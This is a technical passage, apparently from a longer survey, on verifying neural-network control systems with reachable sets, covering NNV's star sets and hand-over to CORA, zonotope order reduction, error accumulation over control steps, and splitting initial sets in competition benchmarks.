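In the 2020 NNV paper, Tran and colleagues repeat this explanation. They write that, for linear plants, star sets can eliminate the "explosion of conservativeness" seen with polyhedra, because the same predicate variables define both states and inputs. But they did not run the polyhedron method on cruise control. Their cruise control experiment compares a linear plant with a non-linear one that includes air drag. The approximate method took 9 to 19 s per speed band with the linear plant, and was on average 22.7 times faster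 than the analysis of the non-linear plant. With drag, NNV reported all six bands as unsafe. That verdict rests on simulated violations, so over-approximation in the computed sets cannot explain the difference from the linear plant.

In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues applied the approach to an underwater vehicle that must stay at least 2 m from the centre of an obstacle. The original simulator was too complicated to analyse, so they fitted an eight-state linear model of the plant to recorded manoeuvres. They also trained two networks to replace the sonar and a non-linear function behind the controller. NNV computed the outputs of all three networks exactly and enclosed the plant's states in a box after every step. It proved three of four scenarios safe over 24 to 30 s. In the fourth, the vehicle started within 17 m of the obstacle and headed towards it. The computed set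 touched the unsafe region after 11 s, so the result was inconclusive.

Two discrepancies limit what one can learn from this study. According to the text, only the intervals for the vehicle's x and y positions go back to the sonar network, which would cut their links to the other states. The pseudocode instead passes on the plant's full output set, which would preserve those links within a step. For the inconclusive scenario, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say that every initial state varies by ±0.0001, but the interval they list for the first state runs from −0.0443 to 0.0441. This interval is more than 400 times the stated width, and its upper bound seems to be missing a minus sign. If NNV ran with this interval, the larger initial set may account for the failed proof.

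### What it costs to keep the links

In exact analysis, the number of stars grows. When the number of control steps for the braking system increased from 5 to 50, the exact method's runtime rose from 12 s to 831 s (67 times as long), while the runtime of the approximate method, which uses boxing, rose from 10 s to 104 s (about ten times as long).

Relaxing the network and carrying all its weights forward avoids both the boxing and the growing number of sets. Zhang and Xu's approximate method does this with a single constrained zonotope, but the description of that set grows at every step. If all 100 neurons in the cruise control network were uncertain at every step, a star would gain 100 weights and 300 inequalities per control step, or 5,000 weights and 15,000 inequalities after 50 steps. Zhang and Xu's representation needs four new weights per uncertain neuron, so it could reach 20,000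 weights. To compute each bound, the tool must solve a linear program over all the weights and constraints accumulated so far.

The method works well over a few steps. Zhang and Xu tested it for five steps on the double integrator with a small ReLU network, and measured how much larger each final set was than the exact set, as a fraction of the exact set's size.

| Method | Relative excess | Time (s) |
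|---|---|---|
| Exact constrained zonotopes | 0 | 1.2 |
| Approximate constrained zonotopes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Linear bounds on the network (Reach-LP) | 330 | 0.03 |
| Reach-LP with a split initial set | 19 | 0.9 |
| Quadratic bounds on the network (Reach-SDP) | 207 | 56 |
| Reach-SDP with a split initial set | 11 | 2,049 |

The competing methods also bound the network differently, so the gaps do not measure the value of shared weights alone. Five steps are too few to show how the growing description affects running time. For longer runs, Zhang and Xu recommend order reduction, which replaces a set with a simpler one that has fewer weights. The simpler set usually has to be larger, which brings back some of the excess the extra weights had prevented.

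### Handing sets over to a non-linear plant

The formula for the next star assumes a linear plant. For a non-linear plant, NNV calls CORA, a separate toolbox that computes reachable sets of differential equations with zonotopes. The analysis then alternates between the two programs, and it keeps the link between state and input only if one program passes that link to the other.

Tran and colleagues outlined the procedure in 2019. CORA divides each control step into smaller time steps and computes one zonotope for each. Every zonotope is also a star, so NNV can use the last one as the network's input set without approximation. NNV then computes the network's outputs with the exact star algorithm. CORA uses these outputs in the next control step, with the same zonotope as the plant's initial set.

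The current documentation, NNV's *Neural Network Control Systems*, confirms that the class for non-linear plants is built on CORA's zonotope method. It also lists a user-adjustable limit on the order of the zonotopes, which is the number of basis vectors per state variable. The cruise control example in NNV's *Control Systems* sets this limit to 20, so with six state variables a set can have up to 120 basis vectors. That leaves plenty of room for links between the state variables, and neither description mentions the boxing used in the approximate method for linear plants.

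The papers and documentation do not explain how the network's output reaches CORA, but one can infer part of it. After cuts or triangle relaxations, the output set is generally a star with inequalities between its weights, which a zonotope cannot represent, so some conversion has to enclose it in a zonotope or a box. The exact algorithm can produce many control stars, but the 2019 description has only one plant set per control step, so NNV presumably merges the stars before calling CORA.

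| Stage of the control step | What it can lose | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The last plant zonotope becomes the network's input star | nothing | documented |
| The star passes through the network | nothing with the exact algorithm; triangle excess with the approximate one | documented |
| NNV merges the control stars | which states lead to which star | inferred |
| A zonotope or box encloses the control set | inequalities between the weights; with a box, also links between several control inputs | inferred; the choice of shape is unknown |
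| CORA receives the state set and the control set | the link between state and input, if the two sets arrive separately | inferred |
| CORA limits the order of its zonotopes | some links between state variables | the setting is documented; its effect depends on the plant |

For cruise control, the shape of the control set matters less than its link to the state. There is only one control input, so the set is an interval once any gaps are filled in, and a box represents an interval exactly. The serious loss of precision occurs if CORA receives this interval without its relation to the state, because the plant analysis then has to combine every state with every command, as in the 2.1 example. In principle, a tool can avoid this by treating the held input as an additional state variable that stays constant during the control step, and passing on one joint set. A zonotope around that joint set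 would keep at least part of the link.

Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe (2021), in *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes*, write that NNV's combination of stars and CORA "suffers from the loss of dependencies when switching between the set representations." This is consistent with states and inputs being handed over separately, although they do not say which conversion causes the loss or measure its size, and they were presenting a competing method. Their statement does not contradict the claim in the NNV papers that shared predicate variables preserve the link, since the explicit derivation and the comparison with polyhedra both concern linear plants.

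The 2019 cruise control experiment offers some indirect evidence. Tran and colleagues tested four ReLU controllers with the non-linear plant and divided the lead car's starting range, 90 to 110 m, into ten 2 m bands.

| Controller (hidden layers × neurons) | Bands proved safe, out of 10 | Time per band (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 20 | 9 | 210–265 |
| 5 × 20 | 10 | 289–360 |
| 7 × 20 | 7 | 393–598 |
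| 10 × 20 | 5 | 1,762–3,852 |

Random simulations found no violation in any of the nine uncertain cases. If the controllers are safe in those cases, the over-approximation must have arisen in the hand-over or in CORA's treatment of the plant, because the procedure used the exact algorithm for the network rather than the triangle relaxation. The larger networks did worse, possibly because merging more control stars loses more precision. Their outputs may instead vary more steeply with the state, or they may keep a smaller margin, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

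A proof can succeed even if the link is lost. Suppose that in the cruise control benchmark the computed commands differ from the true ones by at most 0.5 m/s². After 5 s, the ego car's speed is then wrong by at most 2.5 m/s and its position by at most 6.25 m. Because the safe distance includes 1.4 times the speed, D_rel − D_safe is wrong by less than 10 m. This is within the estimated margin of about 15 m, so the proof can still succeed. CartPole's margin is at most 0.001, which is too small for such errors. An upright pole falls over without control, so a set that has completely lost the link keeps growing for 400 control steps.

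## Non-linear plants and error growth over control steps

When the plant is non-linear, NNV uses star sets only for the network and computes the plant's motion with CORA, because a non-linear map would bend a star's flat faces. The *Manual* for CORA's 2026 version, by Althoff, Kochdumper and colleagues, lists eleven basic set representations, of which NNV uses zonotopes. Some of the over-approximation in NNV's results on benchmarks such as cruise control, the pendulum and CartPole may therefore come from zonotopes rather than stars.

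### One control step through the plant

Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues, in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*, set out this kind of algorithm in detail. CORA divides each control step into shorter time steps of length Δt. In each time step, it does the following:

1. It chooses an expansion point near the centre of the current set, moved forward by half a time step along the plant's motion.
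2. It replaces the plant's equations by their linear approximation at that point, ẋ ≈ Ax + Bu + w, and encloses the difference between the two in an error set Ψ.
3. It moves the zonotope through the linear system by multiplying it with the matrix exponential e^(AΔt) and adding the effect of the control input.
4. It adds the effect of Ψ over the time step, which is roughly Δt·Ψ.
5. It reduces the number of vectors in the resulting zonotope.

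Zonotopes work well for the third step because applying a linear map to a zonotope, or adding two zonotopes, gives another zonotope. Most of the excess comes from the second and fifth steps.

For a function of one variable, Taylor's theorem gives the difference in the second step exactly:

f(x) = f(x\*) + f′(x\*)(x − x\*) + ½f″(ξ)(x − x\*)²

The last term is the Lagrange remainder. Because ξ is an unknown point between x and x\*, the tool takes the remainder's worst case over the whole set, usually with interval arithmetic. This gives an interval for each state variable, and the intervals convert directly into a box-shaped zonotope, as *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis Using Matrix Zonotopes* (2020) explains.

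The remainder depends on the states the plant visits during the time step, and the computed set of those states depends on the remainder. CORA therefore starts with a guess for Ψ, computes the resulting error, and enlarges the guess until the error fits inside it. This loop may not converge if the set of states is large or the time step is long.

An example plant in NNV's documentation has the equations ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = −9.81 sin x₁ + u, which describe a pendulum one metre long. Suppose the pendulum is at rest at an angle between 0.9 and 1.1 radians, with u = 0. Around x₁ = 1, the linear approximation is ẋ₂ ≈ −8.25 − 5.30(x₁ − 1). The remainder lies between 0 and ½ · 9.81 · sin(1.1) · 0.1², or about 0.044 rad/s². Over a control step of 0.05 s, the remainder widens the range of the angular velocity by about 0.0022 rad/s.

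Each angle has its own remainder, which is zero at x₁ = 1 and largest at the two ends of the range. The error set omits this relation, so the next zonotope combines every angle with every remainder. Wetzlinger and colleagues contrast this with "polynomialization", which keeps the relation by using non-convex sets. NNV's *Neural ODEs*, a tutorial on differential equations that contain a neural network, uses linearisation in its example settings.

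The remainder grows with the square of the set's width. It reaches 0.18 rad/s² for angles between 0.8 and 1.2, about four times as much as before, but only 0.011 rad/s² for angles between 0.95 and 1.05.

Linearisation error also depends on how strongly the plant's equations curve. In cruise control, the only non-linear term is the air drag, −0.0001v². Even if each car's computed speeds spanned 10 m/s, the remainder would be at most 0.0025 m/s³ per car. Over 5 s, this would widen the range of D_rel − D_safe by less than 4 cm, ignoring the controller's response. Linearisation error is therefore unlikely to explain the cruise control bands that Tran and colleagues could not prove safe in 2019, unless the margins there were only a few centimetres or the drag coefficient was much larger. The hand-over between NNV and CORA is the more likely source.

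The hand-over can also add excess if NNV passes the control set to CORA as a time-varying input. In the problem that Wetzlinger and colleagues define, the input may take any value in its set at any moment, but a network's output stays constant for a whole control step. CORA would then also cover commands that vary within the step. Treating the held command as an extra state variable, the remedy mentioned earlier for the lost link, would also rule out this variation.

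### Order reduction and the wrapping effect

Each time step adds vectors to the zonotope. If all six equations of a six-state plant are non-linear, the remainder alone adds at least six vectors per step. The cruise control example's settings allow at most 120 vectors, and at this rate a zonotope that starts as a box reaches that limit within 20 steps. After that, the tool has to discard vectors as fast as it adds them.

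Order reduction does this by splitting the zonotope into two parts, enclosing one part in a box, and adding the box to the other part. A common criterion selects vectors that are short or nearly parallel to an axis. In a zonotope with the vectors (1, 1), (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1), these are the last three. Together they extend 0.3 in the first direction and 0.2 in the second, so the vectors (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.2) replace them.

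The ranges of x₁ and x₂ do not change, but x₁ − x₂ can now differ from its central value by up to 0.5 instead of 0.3, because the box drops the link between x₁ and x₂ given by the vector (0.1, 0.1). Bounds on such differences can matter for a proof, as in cruise control, where the requirement concerns the difference between the two cars' positions.

The extreme case is a tool that encloses the entire set in an axis-aligned box at every step. If a plant rotates a square by 45 degrees per step, the smallest such box around the rotated square has sides √2 times as long. The next step rotates this larger box, and the tool encloses it in a box again. After 10 steps, the side has grown by a factor of (√2)¹⁰ = 32, although the true set is still a square of the original size. A tool using stars or zonotopes would rotate the set's vectors and add no excess.

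This is purely the wrapping effect, and smaller steps make it worse. If the same total rotation takes 100 steps of 4.5 degrees, each box is only 7.5% wider than the last, but the side grows by a factor of about 1,430 over all 100 steps. As the number of steps increases, the factor approaches 2,576.

CORA boxes only part of the zonotope, so its sets grow much more slowly than this. Still, Wetzlinger and colleagues write that no existing algorithm for non-linear systems is free of wrapping. Zhang and colleagues use the term more broadly, for the loose sets that result, after a few control steps, from feeding the output range of a network tool into a separate plant tool, even when both tools are precise on their own.

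### What the settings trade off

NNV lets the user set the main parameters of CORA's algorithm, including the reach step, which is the length of a time step. Shorter steps take more computing time and reduce only some of the error. In the pendulum example, treating the 0.05 s control step as a single time step widens the angular velocity range by about 0.0027 rad/s. Five steps of 0.01 s reduce this to 0.0022 rad/s, but fifty steps of 0.001 s also give 0.0022 rad/s. The pendulum moves less between linearisations when the steps are shorter, but the set is as wide as before, and the remainder across that width still acts for the full 0.05 s.

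In Wetzlinger and colleagues' general formulation, the error of one time step is Δt multiplied by the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with Δt and one that depends on the width of the set. The number of time steps grows as 1/Δt, which cancels the factor Δt when the errors are added, so only the second term remains as Δt approaches zero.

Shorter time steps also mean more reductions. Wetzlinger and colleagues estimate that each reduction multiplies the radius of the set by up to 1 + 2ζ, where ζ is the error they allow in one reduction, as a fraction of the set's diagonal. In their linearisation method ζ is 0.0005, so the factor is at most 1.001. If every reduction reached that maximum, reduction alone would multiply the radius by 2.7 over a 10 s run with time steps of 0.01 s, and by about 22,000 with steps of 0.001 s. The best time step therefore lies between the extremes and differs from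 plant to plant.

| Source of excess | Does a shorter time step reduce it? |
|---|---|
| Curvature over the distance the set moves in one time step | yes |
| Curvature across the width of the set | no |
| Cutting off the series for the matrix exponential | yes, as do more Taylor terms |
| Enclosing the motion between two time points | yes; this excess can spoil a proof but does not enter the next step |
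| Order reduction | no; more steps mean more reductions |
| Relaxation of the network | no; the network runs once per control step |
| Losing the link between state and input | no |

NNV's examples use 4 Taylor terms, and NNV gives 4 to 6 as typical. According to the tutorial, these terms approximate the non-linear dynamics, which suggests that adding more would shrink the remainder. In the algorithm of Wetzlinger and colleagues, however, the number of terms in the matrix exponential series and the order of the plant's approximation are separate parameters. NNV's tensor order setting presumably controls the order of the approximation. If so, the Taylor terms belong to the matrix exponential series, and adding more soon stops helping.

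The zonotope order limits how many vectors the tool keeps, so a higher value preserves more links between state variables but requires more memory and time. NNV's examples use 20, within a typical range of 20 to 50. The tutorial describes the order as the maximum number of vectors, but Wetzlinger and colleagues define it as the number per state variable, which would allow 100 vectors in the tutorial's five-state example. Under either definition, the order limits the number of vectors but not the error. Wetzlinger and colleagues instead fix the permitted error and keep as many vectors as it requires.

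NNV's documentation describes the last setting only as "Maximum allowed error", and its example sets it to 0.001 for each state. To enforce this limit, a tool would have to shorten the time step, split the set or stop, because the limit alone does not make the remainder smaller.

Good values for an algorithm's settings can change during a run. Wetzlinger and colleagues analysed a three-state model of an algal bloom over 100 s, with an algorithm that adjusts its settings automatically. When the trajectories turned sharply after about 11 s, the time step fell to 0.012 s and the zonotope order rose to 20. Later, the time step increased to about 0.4 s. The number of Taylor terms stayed between 4 and 6 for the linear part and at 2 or 3 for the error part.

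NNV's examples fix all these values in advance, so the user has to tune them for the most difficult moment or accept a looser enclosure at that point. Wetzlinger and colleagues warn that poor tuning can prevent a tool from verifying a property that it could verify with a tighter enclosure.

### How errors accumulate

Let e_k be the excess of the computed set after k control steps. Suppose that enclosing one control step adds at most d to the excess, and that the enclosure multiplies any earlier excess by at most L. Then

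e_(k+1) ≤ L·e_k + d.

If the analysis starts from the exact initial set, the excess is at most d after one step, Ld + d after two, and L²d + Ld + d after three. Summing the series gives

e_k ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)) = d(L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is simply kd. The table shows the bound for d = 0.001.

| L | After 20 steps | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0088 | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
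| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0.022 | 0.064 | 14 |
| 1.05 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 8 × 10⁸ |

The choice between these values of L changes the bound by less than a factor of four over 20 steps, but over 500 steps, the length of the CartPole benchmark, it determines whether the bound is useful. Reducing d to a tenth divides every entry by ten, while lowering L from 1.05 to 1.01 divides the last entry by about 55 million. For long runs, enclosing each step more precisely helps little unless it also lowers L.

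L is a property of the enclosure, not of the true system. In the earlier loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9x(k), the true set shrinks to 0.3 times its size at every step. A tool that drops the link between state and input multiplies its set by 2.1, so L is 2.1. The error d added at each step is 1.8 times the true radius, so it shrinks with the true set. The total excess still grows exponentially, because each step multiplies the excess from earlier steps by 2.1.

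For interval enclosures and a continuously acting network, *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* proves that the error at time t is at most

e^(ct) · (initial error) + ℓ · (network error) · (e^(ct) − 1)/c,

plus a similar term for disturbances. The constant ℓ measures how strongly the control input affects the plant. Looking at this bound every δ seconds gives the formula above, with L = e^(cδ). The rate c describes how the lower and upper ends of the computed interval move apart or together, which again makes it a property of the enclosure.

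The paper also gives a simple upper limit for c, which is the plant's rate without feedback plus the product of ℓ and the steepest slope of the bounds on the network. The network's term is added even if the controller stabilises the plant, so this limit, like the 2.1 in the example, treats stabilising feedback as destabilising. The actual rate can be lower when the enclosure keeps some of the link.

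Estimating growth from the equations of the true loop has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues derive a limit on how far two true trajectories can separate during a control step. For the plant ẋ = u with u = −x and a control step of 0.5 s, their formula allows the distance to grow by a factor of 1.5, but it shrinks by half. The formula is valid, but it ignores the signs of the plant's and the network's slopes.

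### How a growing set feeds its own error

So far, d and L have been fixed numbers, but in a real analysis both depend on the size of the set. The linearisation remainder grows with the square of the set's width. A wider set also means that more neurons have inputs that can be either positive or negative, and each of these neurons adds a triangle relaxation.

A neuron that computes ReLU(x − 0.3) causes no error when x is between −0.3 and 0.3. If x ranges over ±0.4, the neuron's input ranges from −0.7 to 0.1, and the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to 0.09 too high. If x ranges over ±0.6, the excess can reach 0.23.

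A loop with quadratic drag shows the consequences. Let the closed loop be

x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.5x(k)|x(k)|.

The linear term 0.9x and the drag both slow the system down. A tool that linearises at zero keeps 0.9x and encloses the drag in ±0.5r², where r is the radius of the set. The drag reduces the true radius to 0.9r − 0.5r², but the enclosure also allows the drag to push outwards, so the tool computes 0.9r + 0.5r².

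| Control steps | True radius, starting from 0.15 | Computed radius | True radius, starting from 0.25 | Computed radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.065 | 0.13 | 0.091 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.11 | 0.044 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0.081 | 0.024 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.058 | 0.013 | 20 |

The two true sets behave almost alike, but one computed set shrinks while the other grows without bound. The threshold is a radius of 0.2, at which the computed radius stays constant. Both d and L increase with the radius r, since the remainder d is 0.5r² and L, the factor that multiplies any small extra width, is about 0.9 + r. L is therefore about 0.95 at a radius of 0.05 and 1.15 at 0.25.

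In the larger run, the computed radius grows by only a few per cent per step for the first ten steps, then increases fifty-fold over the last ten. A proof that works for 10 steps may therefore fail at 20, and modestly shrinking the initial set can change the verdict from unknown to verified.

### When growth stays bounded

If L is below 1, the accumulated excess never exceeds d/(1 − L), however long the run. With d = 0.001 and L = 0.9, that limit is 0.01. Similarly, in the continuous-time bound, when c is negative, the effect of the initial uncertainty decays to zero and the network error adds at most a constant.

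The tutorial on neural differential equations describes such a case, in which a five-state system with no external controller moves towards a fixed point from an initial uncertainty of ±0.01 in each state. According to NNV, a plot over 10 s should show the set shrinking. Because there is no separate network, the analysis also cannot lose the link between state and control input.

For the computed set to shrink in a control loop, the true dynamics must contract and the enclosure must keep enough of the dependence of input on state. How much is enough depends on the plant. The loop above, x(k+1) = 1.2x + u with u = −0.9x, and a second loop, x(k+1) = 0.5x + u with u = −0.2x, both reduce to x(k+1) = 0.3x, so their trajectories are identical. If a tool drops the link between state and input, its set grows to 2.1 times its width at each step in the first loop but shrinks to 0.7 times its width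 in the second. The second plant is stable without control, so treating its control input as a disturbance does little harm.

If the plant is unstable without control, losing the link keeps L above 1. Changing the reach step, Taylor terms or zonotope order cannot restore the link, because it was never part of CORA's input.

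## Splitting the initial set to regain precision

The error in each control step depends on the width of the set, so a user can reduce the error by splitting the initial set into smaller parts and analysing each part separately.

Splitting the initial set into narrower parts leaves fewer neurons in the network whose input can take either sign. If a neuron's input ranges over [−1, 2], its triangle has area 1. Cutting the range in the middle gives [0.5, 2], where the neuron needs no triangle, and [−1, 0.5], where the triangle has area 0.25. In the plant, halving the width divides the linearisation remainder by four. The excess from a lost link shrinks only in proportion to the width, so reducing it to a tenth takes ten parts along a dimension, whereas four are enough for the remainder.

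Smaller errors also keep later sets small, so a single cut can change the outcome. In the earlier loop with quadratic drag, x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) − 0.5x(k)|x(k)|, a set that started with radius 0.25 had a computed radius of 20 after 20 steps. Now cut the initial set at zero and linearise each half at its own centre. The computed set for the right half always has the form [0, b], and each step replaces b by 0.9b − 0.375b², compared with 0.9b − 0.5b² for the true set. After 20 steps, b is 0.015 and the true value is 0.013. The left half is a mirror image. (Zero is an especially good place to cut, because the curvature of the drag changes sign there.)

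The combined result is still sound as long as the parts cover the whole initial set. The computed sets for each part contain every trajectory that starts there, so their union over all parts contains every state the system can reach. A safety proof requires the sets for every part to avoid the unsafe states, and a reach proof requires every part to end inside the goal. If the proof fails for one part and no violation is found, the overall verdict is unknown, although the other proofs remain valid for the initial states they cover.

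### What splitting costs

Cutting each of d uncertain dimensions into m parts gives m^d subsets, and each needs its own run. With four parts per dimension, two uncertain dimensions need 16 runs and six need 4,096. The runs are independent, so a tool can do them in parallel, which reduces the elapsed time but not the total computation.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, measured this trade-off on the double integrator over five steps, using a network with two layers of five neurons. They compared the linear bounds of Reach-LP with the slower quadratic bounds of Reach-SDP. The error is how much the computed set's area exceeds that of the smallest box around simulated states, divided by the box's area.

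| Method | Error, whole set | Time (s) | Error, 16 parts | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-LP | 848 | 0.63 | 19.87 | 9.87 |
| Reach-SDP | 206 | 20.31 | 19.35 | 347.14 |

Both methods took about 16 times as long with 16 parts, as expected. Reach-LP's error fell 43-fold, and with splitting it was almost as accurate as Reach-SDP in a thirty-fifth of the time. A fast, loose method can therefore be the better choice when splitting takes little computation. But this plant has only two dimensions, and Everett and colleagues note that splitting helps particularly when the input set is large and has few dimensions.

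### Splits in the 2025 competition

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list how finely the competing tools split the initial sets. In the table, "none" means that they report a successful proof but mention no split.

| Instance | Uncertain dimensions | NNV | JuliaReach | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 35 × 40 = 1,400 (99 s) | 3 × 4 = 12 (11 s) | none (0.6 s) |
| TORA, tanh | 4 | 4 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 768 (64 s) | none (0.4 s) | none (7 s) |
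| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 4 × 4 × 6 × 4 = 384 (118 s) | none (0.5 s) | none (5 s) |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | none (25 s) | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 (232 s) | 4 × 3 = 12 (3 s) |
| Unicycle | 4 | no proof | 3 × 7 = 21 (16 s) | none (10 s) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | no proof | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 (2,399 s) | 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 (67 s) |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2 | split, number not given (405 s) | none (5 s) | 5 × 5 = 25 (21 s) |
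| Navigation, standard controller | 2 | no proof | no proof | 40 × 16 = 640 (129 s) |
| Quadrotor | 6 | no proof | no proof | 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 (3,485 s) |

(TORA is a cart on a spring, steadied by a rotating weight. In the navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal.)

The number of parts is a rough measure of conservativeness. The margin on a given instance is the same for all tools, so a tool that needs smaller parts probably adds more excess per run. By this measure, NNV is much more conservative than JuliaReach on the pendulum and on the tanh and sigmoid versions of TORA. The order reverses on the ReLU version, where NNV apparently needed no split and JuliaReach needed 240 parts. This may be because star sets enclose ReLU more tightly than JuliaReach's zonotopes do. However, the requirement also differs, since the system must stay within ±2 in every coordinate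 in the ReLU version but must reach a small goal region in the other two.

Far fewer parts might have been enough, because the NNV team seems to have chosen a convenient width and refined it where necessary rather than searching for the coarsest grid that worked. The pendulum's initial set measures 0.175 by 0.2, so NNV's grid consists of squares with sides of 0.005. In the sigmoid version of TORA, every part is also 0.005 wide in all four dimensions. The tanh version differs only in one dimension, where the width is 0.0025.

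A team can also choose between splitting the initial set into more parts and making each run more precise. JuliaReach used an error tolerance of 10⁻⁹ for the pendulum and 0.02 for the two TORA controllers it verified without splitting. It spent about 0.9 s on each part of the pendulum's initial set, while NNV spent about 0.07 s. Shorter time steps in the plant analysis could likewise reduce the number of parts a tool needs, but would slow each run.

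Running times are even harder to compare, because they also depend on the programming language, the code and the use of parallel processing. NNV took almost twice as long on the sigmoid version of TORA as on the tanh version, despite using half as many parts. In 2026, Sasaki and colleagues report the same grids for JuliaReach, but the 240 runs took 66 s instead of 232 s after its developers had rewritten the underlying libraries, a speedup that need not reflect any change in the tool's conservativeness.

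### The quadrotor's six dimensions

The quadrotor's initial position and velocity are each uncertain within ±0.4 in all three directions. Splitting each of these six dimensions into only ten parts would give a million parts. CROWN-Reach took about 58 minutes for its 1,024 parts, even though it processed them in parallel. At that rate, a million parts would take 39 days. NNV's part width of 0.005 would give 160 parts per dimension and 17 trillion in total.

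JuliaReach's quadrotor result shows that splitting can require far too many runs to be practical. The tool verified the quadrotor only for initial values within ±0.004, a hundredth of the required width in every dimension. Covering the full initial set with boxes of that size would take 100⁶, or a trillion, runs of 11 s each. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but even boxes ten times as wide would still require a million runs.

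CROWN-Reach limited the number of runs to 1,024 by splitting the dimensions unevenly. It divided each position coordinate into eight parts and one velocity into two, and left the other two velocities whole. Eight parts in all six dimensions would have required 262,144 runs. CORA completed the whole proof in 30 s, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues mention no split for it. With this many dimensions, making a single run more precise can save far more time than choosing a better grid.

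### Cutting only where necessary

A uniform grid divides easy and difficult regions of the initial set equally finely. Recursive splitting starts with the whole set and cuts a part in two only if its proof fails. Suppose a single dimension is uncertain and only states very close to one end need parts as small as 1/1,024 of the range. A uniform grid takes 1,024 runs, while recursive splitting takes 21, one for the whole set and two after each of ten cuts. The saving is smaller if the difficult states extend along a whole face of the initial set, because the tool must cover that face with small parts.

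In the competition, CORA verified the standard navigation controller in 423 s using recursive splitting. It took only 2 s on the robust controller, which was trained to tolerate uncertainty in the state. CROWN-Reach verified the standard controller in 129 s using a uniform grid of 640 parts.

Precision also depends on which dimensions are cut. Sensitivity-guided methods cut those that affect the result most, which they can estimate from derivatives or simulations. For the unicycle, a simple model of a car, JuliaReach splits the heading into seven parts and one position coordinate into three, and leaves the other two dimensions uncut. The heading varies by only 0.01 radians, but over the roughly 10 m to the goal, an uncorrected heading error of that size moves the car sideways by about 0.1 m, and the goal region extends only 0.2 m to either side.

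*Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* describes a method, ReachMM-CG, that also decides when to cut. In each control step, it treats every box as follows:

1. It moves the box through a fraction of the control step and measures how much the box has grown or shrunk.
2. It extrapolates this change to the end of the step. If the predicted width is within a limit set by the user, it completes the step.
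3. Otherwise, it returns to the start of the step, halves the box in every dimension and repeats the procedure for each of the 2ⁿ smaller boxes, where n is the number of state variables. A maximum depth limits how often it can do this.

Bounding the network usually takes most of the computing time, so the method lets the user stop computing new network bounds below a certain splitting depth. Smaller boxes then reuse the bounds of the larger box that contains them.

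One test used a four-state vehicle model and a network with two layers of 100 ReLU neurons, over five control steps. The baseline was an older method, ReachMM, which does all its splitting at the start. Both methods could split the set at most twice, giving up to 256 boxes.

| New network bounds | Splitting | Time (s) | Volume of final box |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first division only | all at the start | 1.85 | 1.99 |
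| after the first division only | adaptive, width limit 0.2 | 1.58 | 1.69 |
| after the first division only | adaptive, width limit 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.85 |
| after both divisions | all at the start | 4.27 | 0.80 |
| after both divisions | adaptive, width limit 0.2 | 3.33 | 0.79 |
| after both divisions | adaptive, width limit 0.25 | 2.64 | 0.99 |

Adaptive splitting reduced analysis time by 14% to 38%, while the final volume ranged from 15% smaller to 23% larger. When all splits were made at the start, recomputing the network bounds after the second split reduced the volume by 60%, but the analysis took 2.3 times as long. In this test, the choice of which error to reduce mattered more than when the set was split.

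On the double integrator, ReachMM-CG produced a final area of 0.0075 in 0.83 s. Reach-LP gave 0.010 in 3.1 s with a uniform grid and 0.088 in 2.2 s when it used simulations to guide its cuts, so guided cuts don't always give a tighter result than a uniform grid. The comparison covers only two settings per method. It also omits the area of the true set, so the remaining excess is unknown.

### Errors that splitting leaves in place

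Over a long run, the computed set can grow too much for any practical number of parts to offset. In the earlier loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.9x(k), a tool that drops the link between state and input multiplies its radius by 2.1 per step. Starting from radius 1, the tool needs about 167,000 parts to keep each part's radius at 0.01 after ten steps, and 278 million after twenty. More dimensions make the problem worse even when growth is slow. If the computed width of CartPole's set grew by only 1% per control step, it would be 54 times as large after 400 steps. Offsetting this would take 54 parts in each of the four uncertain dimensions, or about 8 million runs.

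Splitting the set during the run, as ReachMM-CG does, can slow further growth. It cannot remove existing excess, because a state the system never visits ends up in one of the new parts, and the tool must still propagate it.

Splitting the initial set cannot remove the error caused by disturbances that enter after the start. With a disturbance of up to ±0.01 per step in the same loop, a tool that drops the link computes a radius of 15 after ten steps, even from a single, exactly known initial state, which cannot be split further. The true radius stays below 0.015. A disturbance that stays constant throughout the run is an exception, because a tool can treat it as an additional initial coordinate and split it like the others. JuliaReach models the unicycle's disturbance as such a constant, although the benchmark specifies only that the disturbance is bounded.

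Splitting the initial set does not increase its smallest margin, so a proof for a smaller initial set does not show that splitting would work for the full one. JuliaReach verified the spacecraft docking benchmark after halving the range of both initial velocity components. This halved the highest initial speed, which raised the smallest initial margin from 0.007 to about 0.2 m/s. If the tool split the full set instead, at least one part would still contain the corner with the 0.007 m/s margin.

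## When a loose reachable set can prove a violation

Splitting the initial set cannot prove a false property, because some part always contains a starting state that leads to a violation. However, even a conservative tool can prove the violation by analyzing a small part of the set.

A computed set that only partly overlaps the unsafe states doesn't show whether the system violates the requirement. But if the whole computed set lies outside the safe states at some moment, so does the true reachable set inside it, and every starting state in that run violates the requirement. This proof is valid however loose the computed set is, although the excess can prevent it by extending into the safe states.

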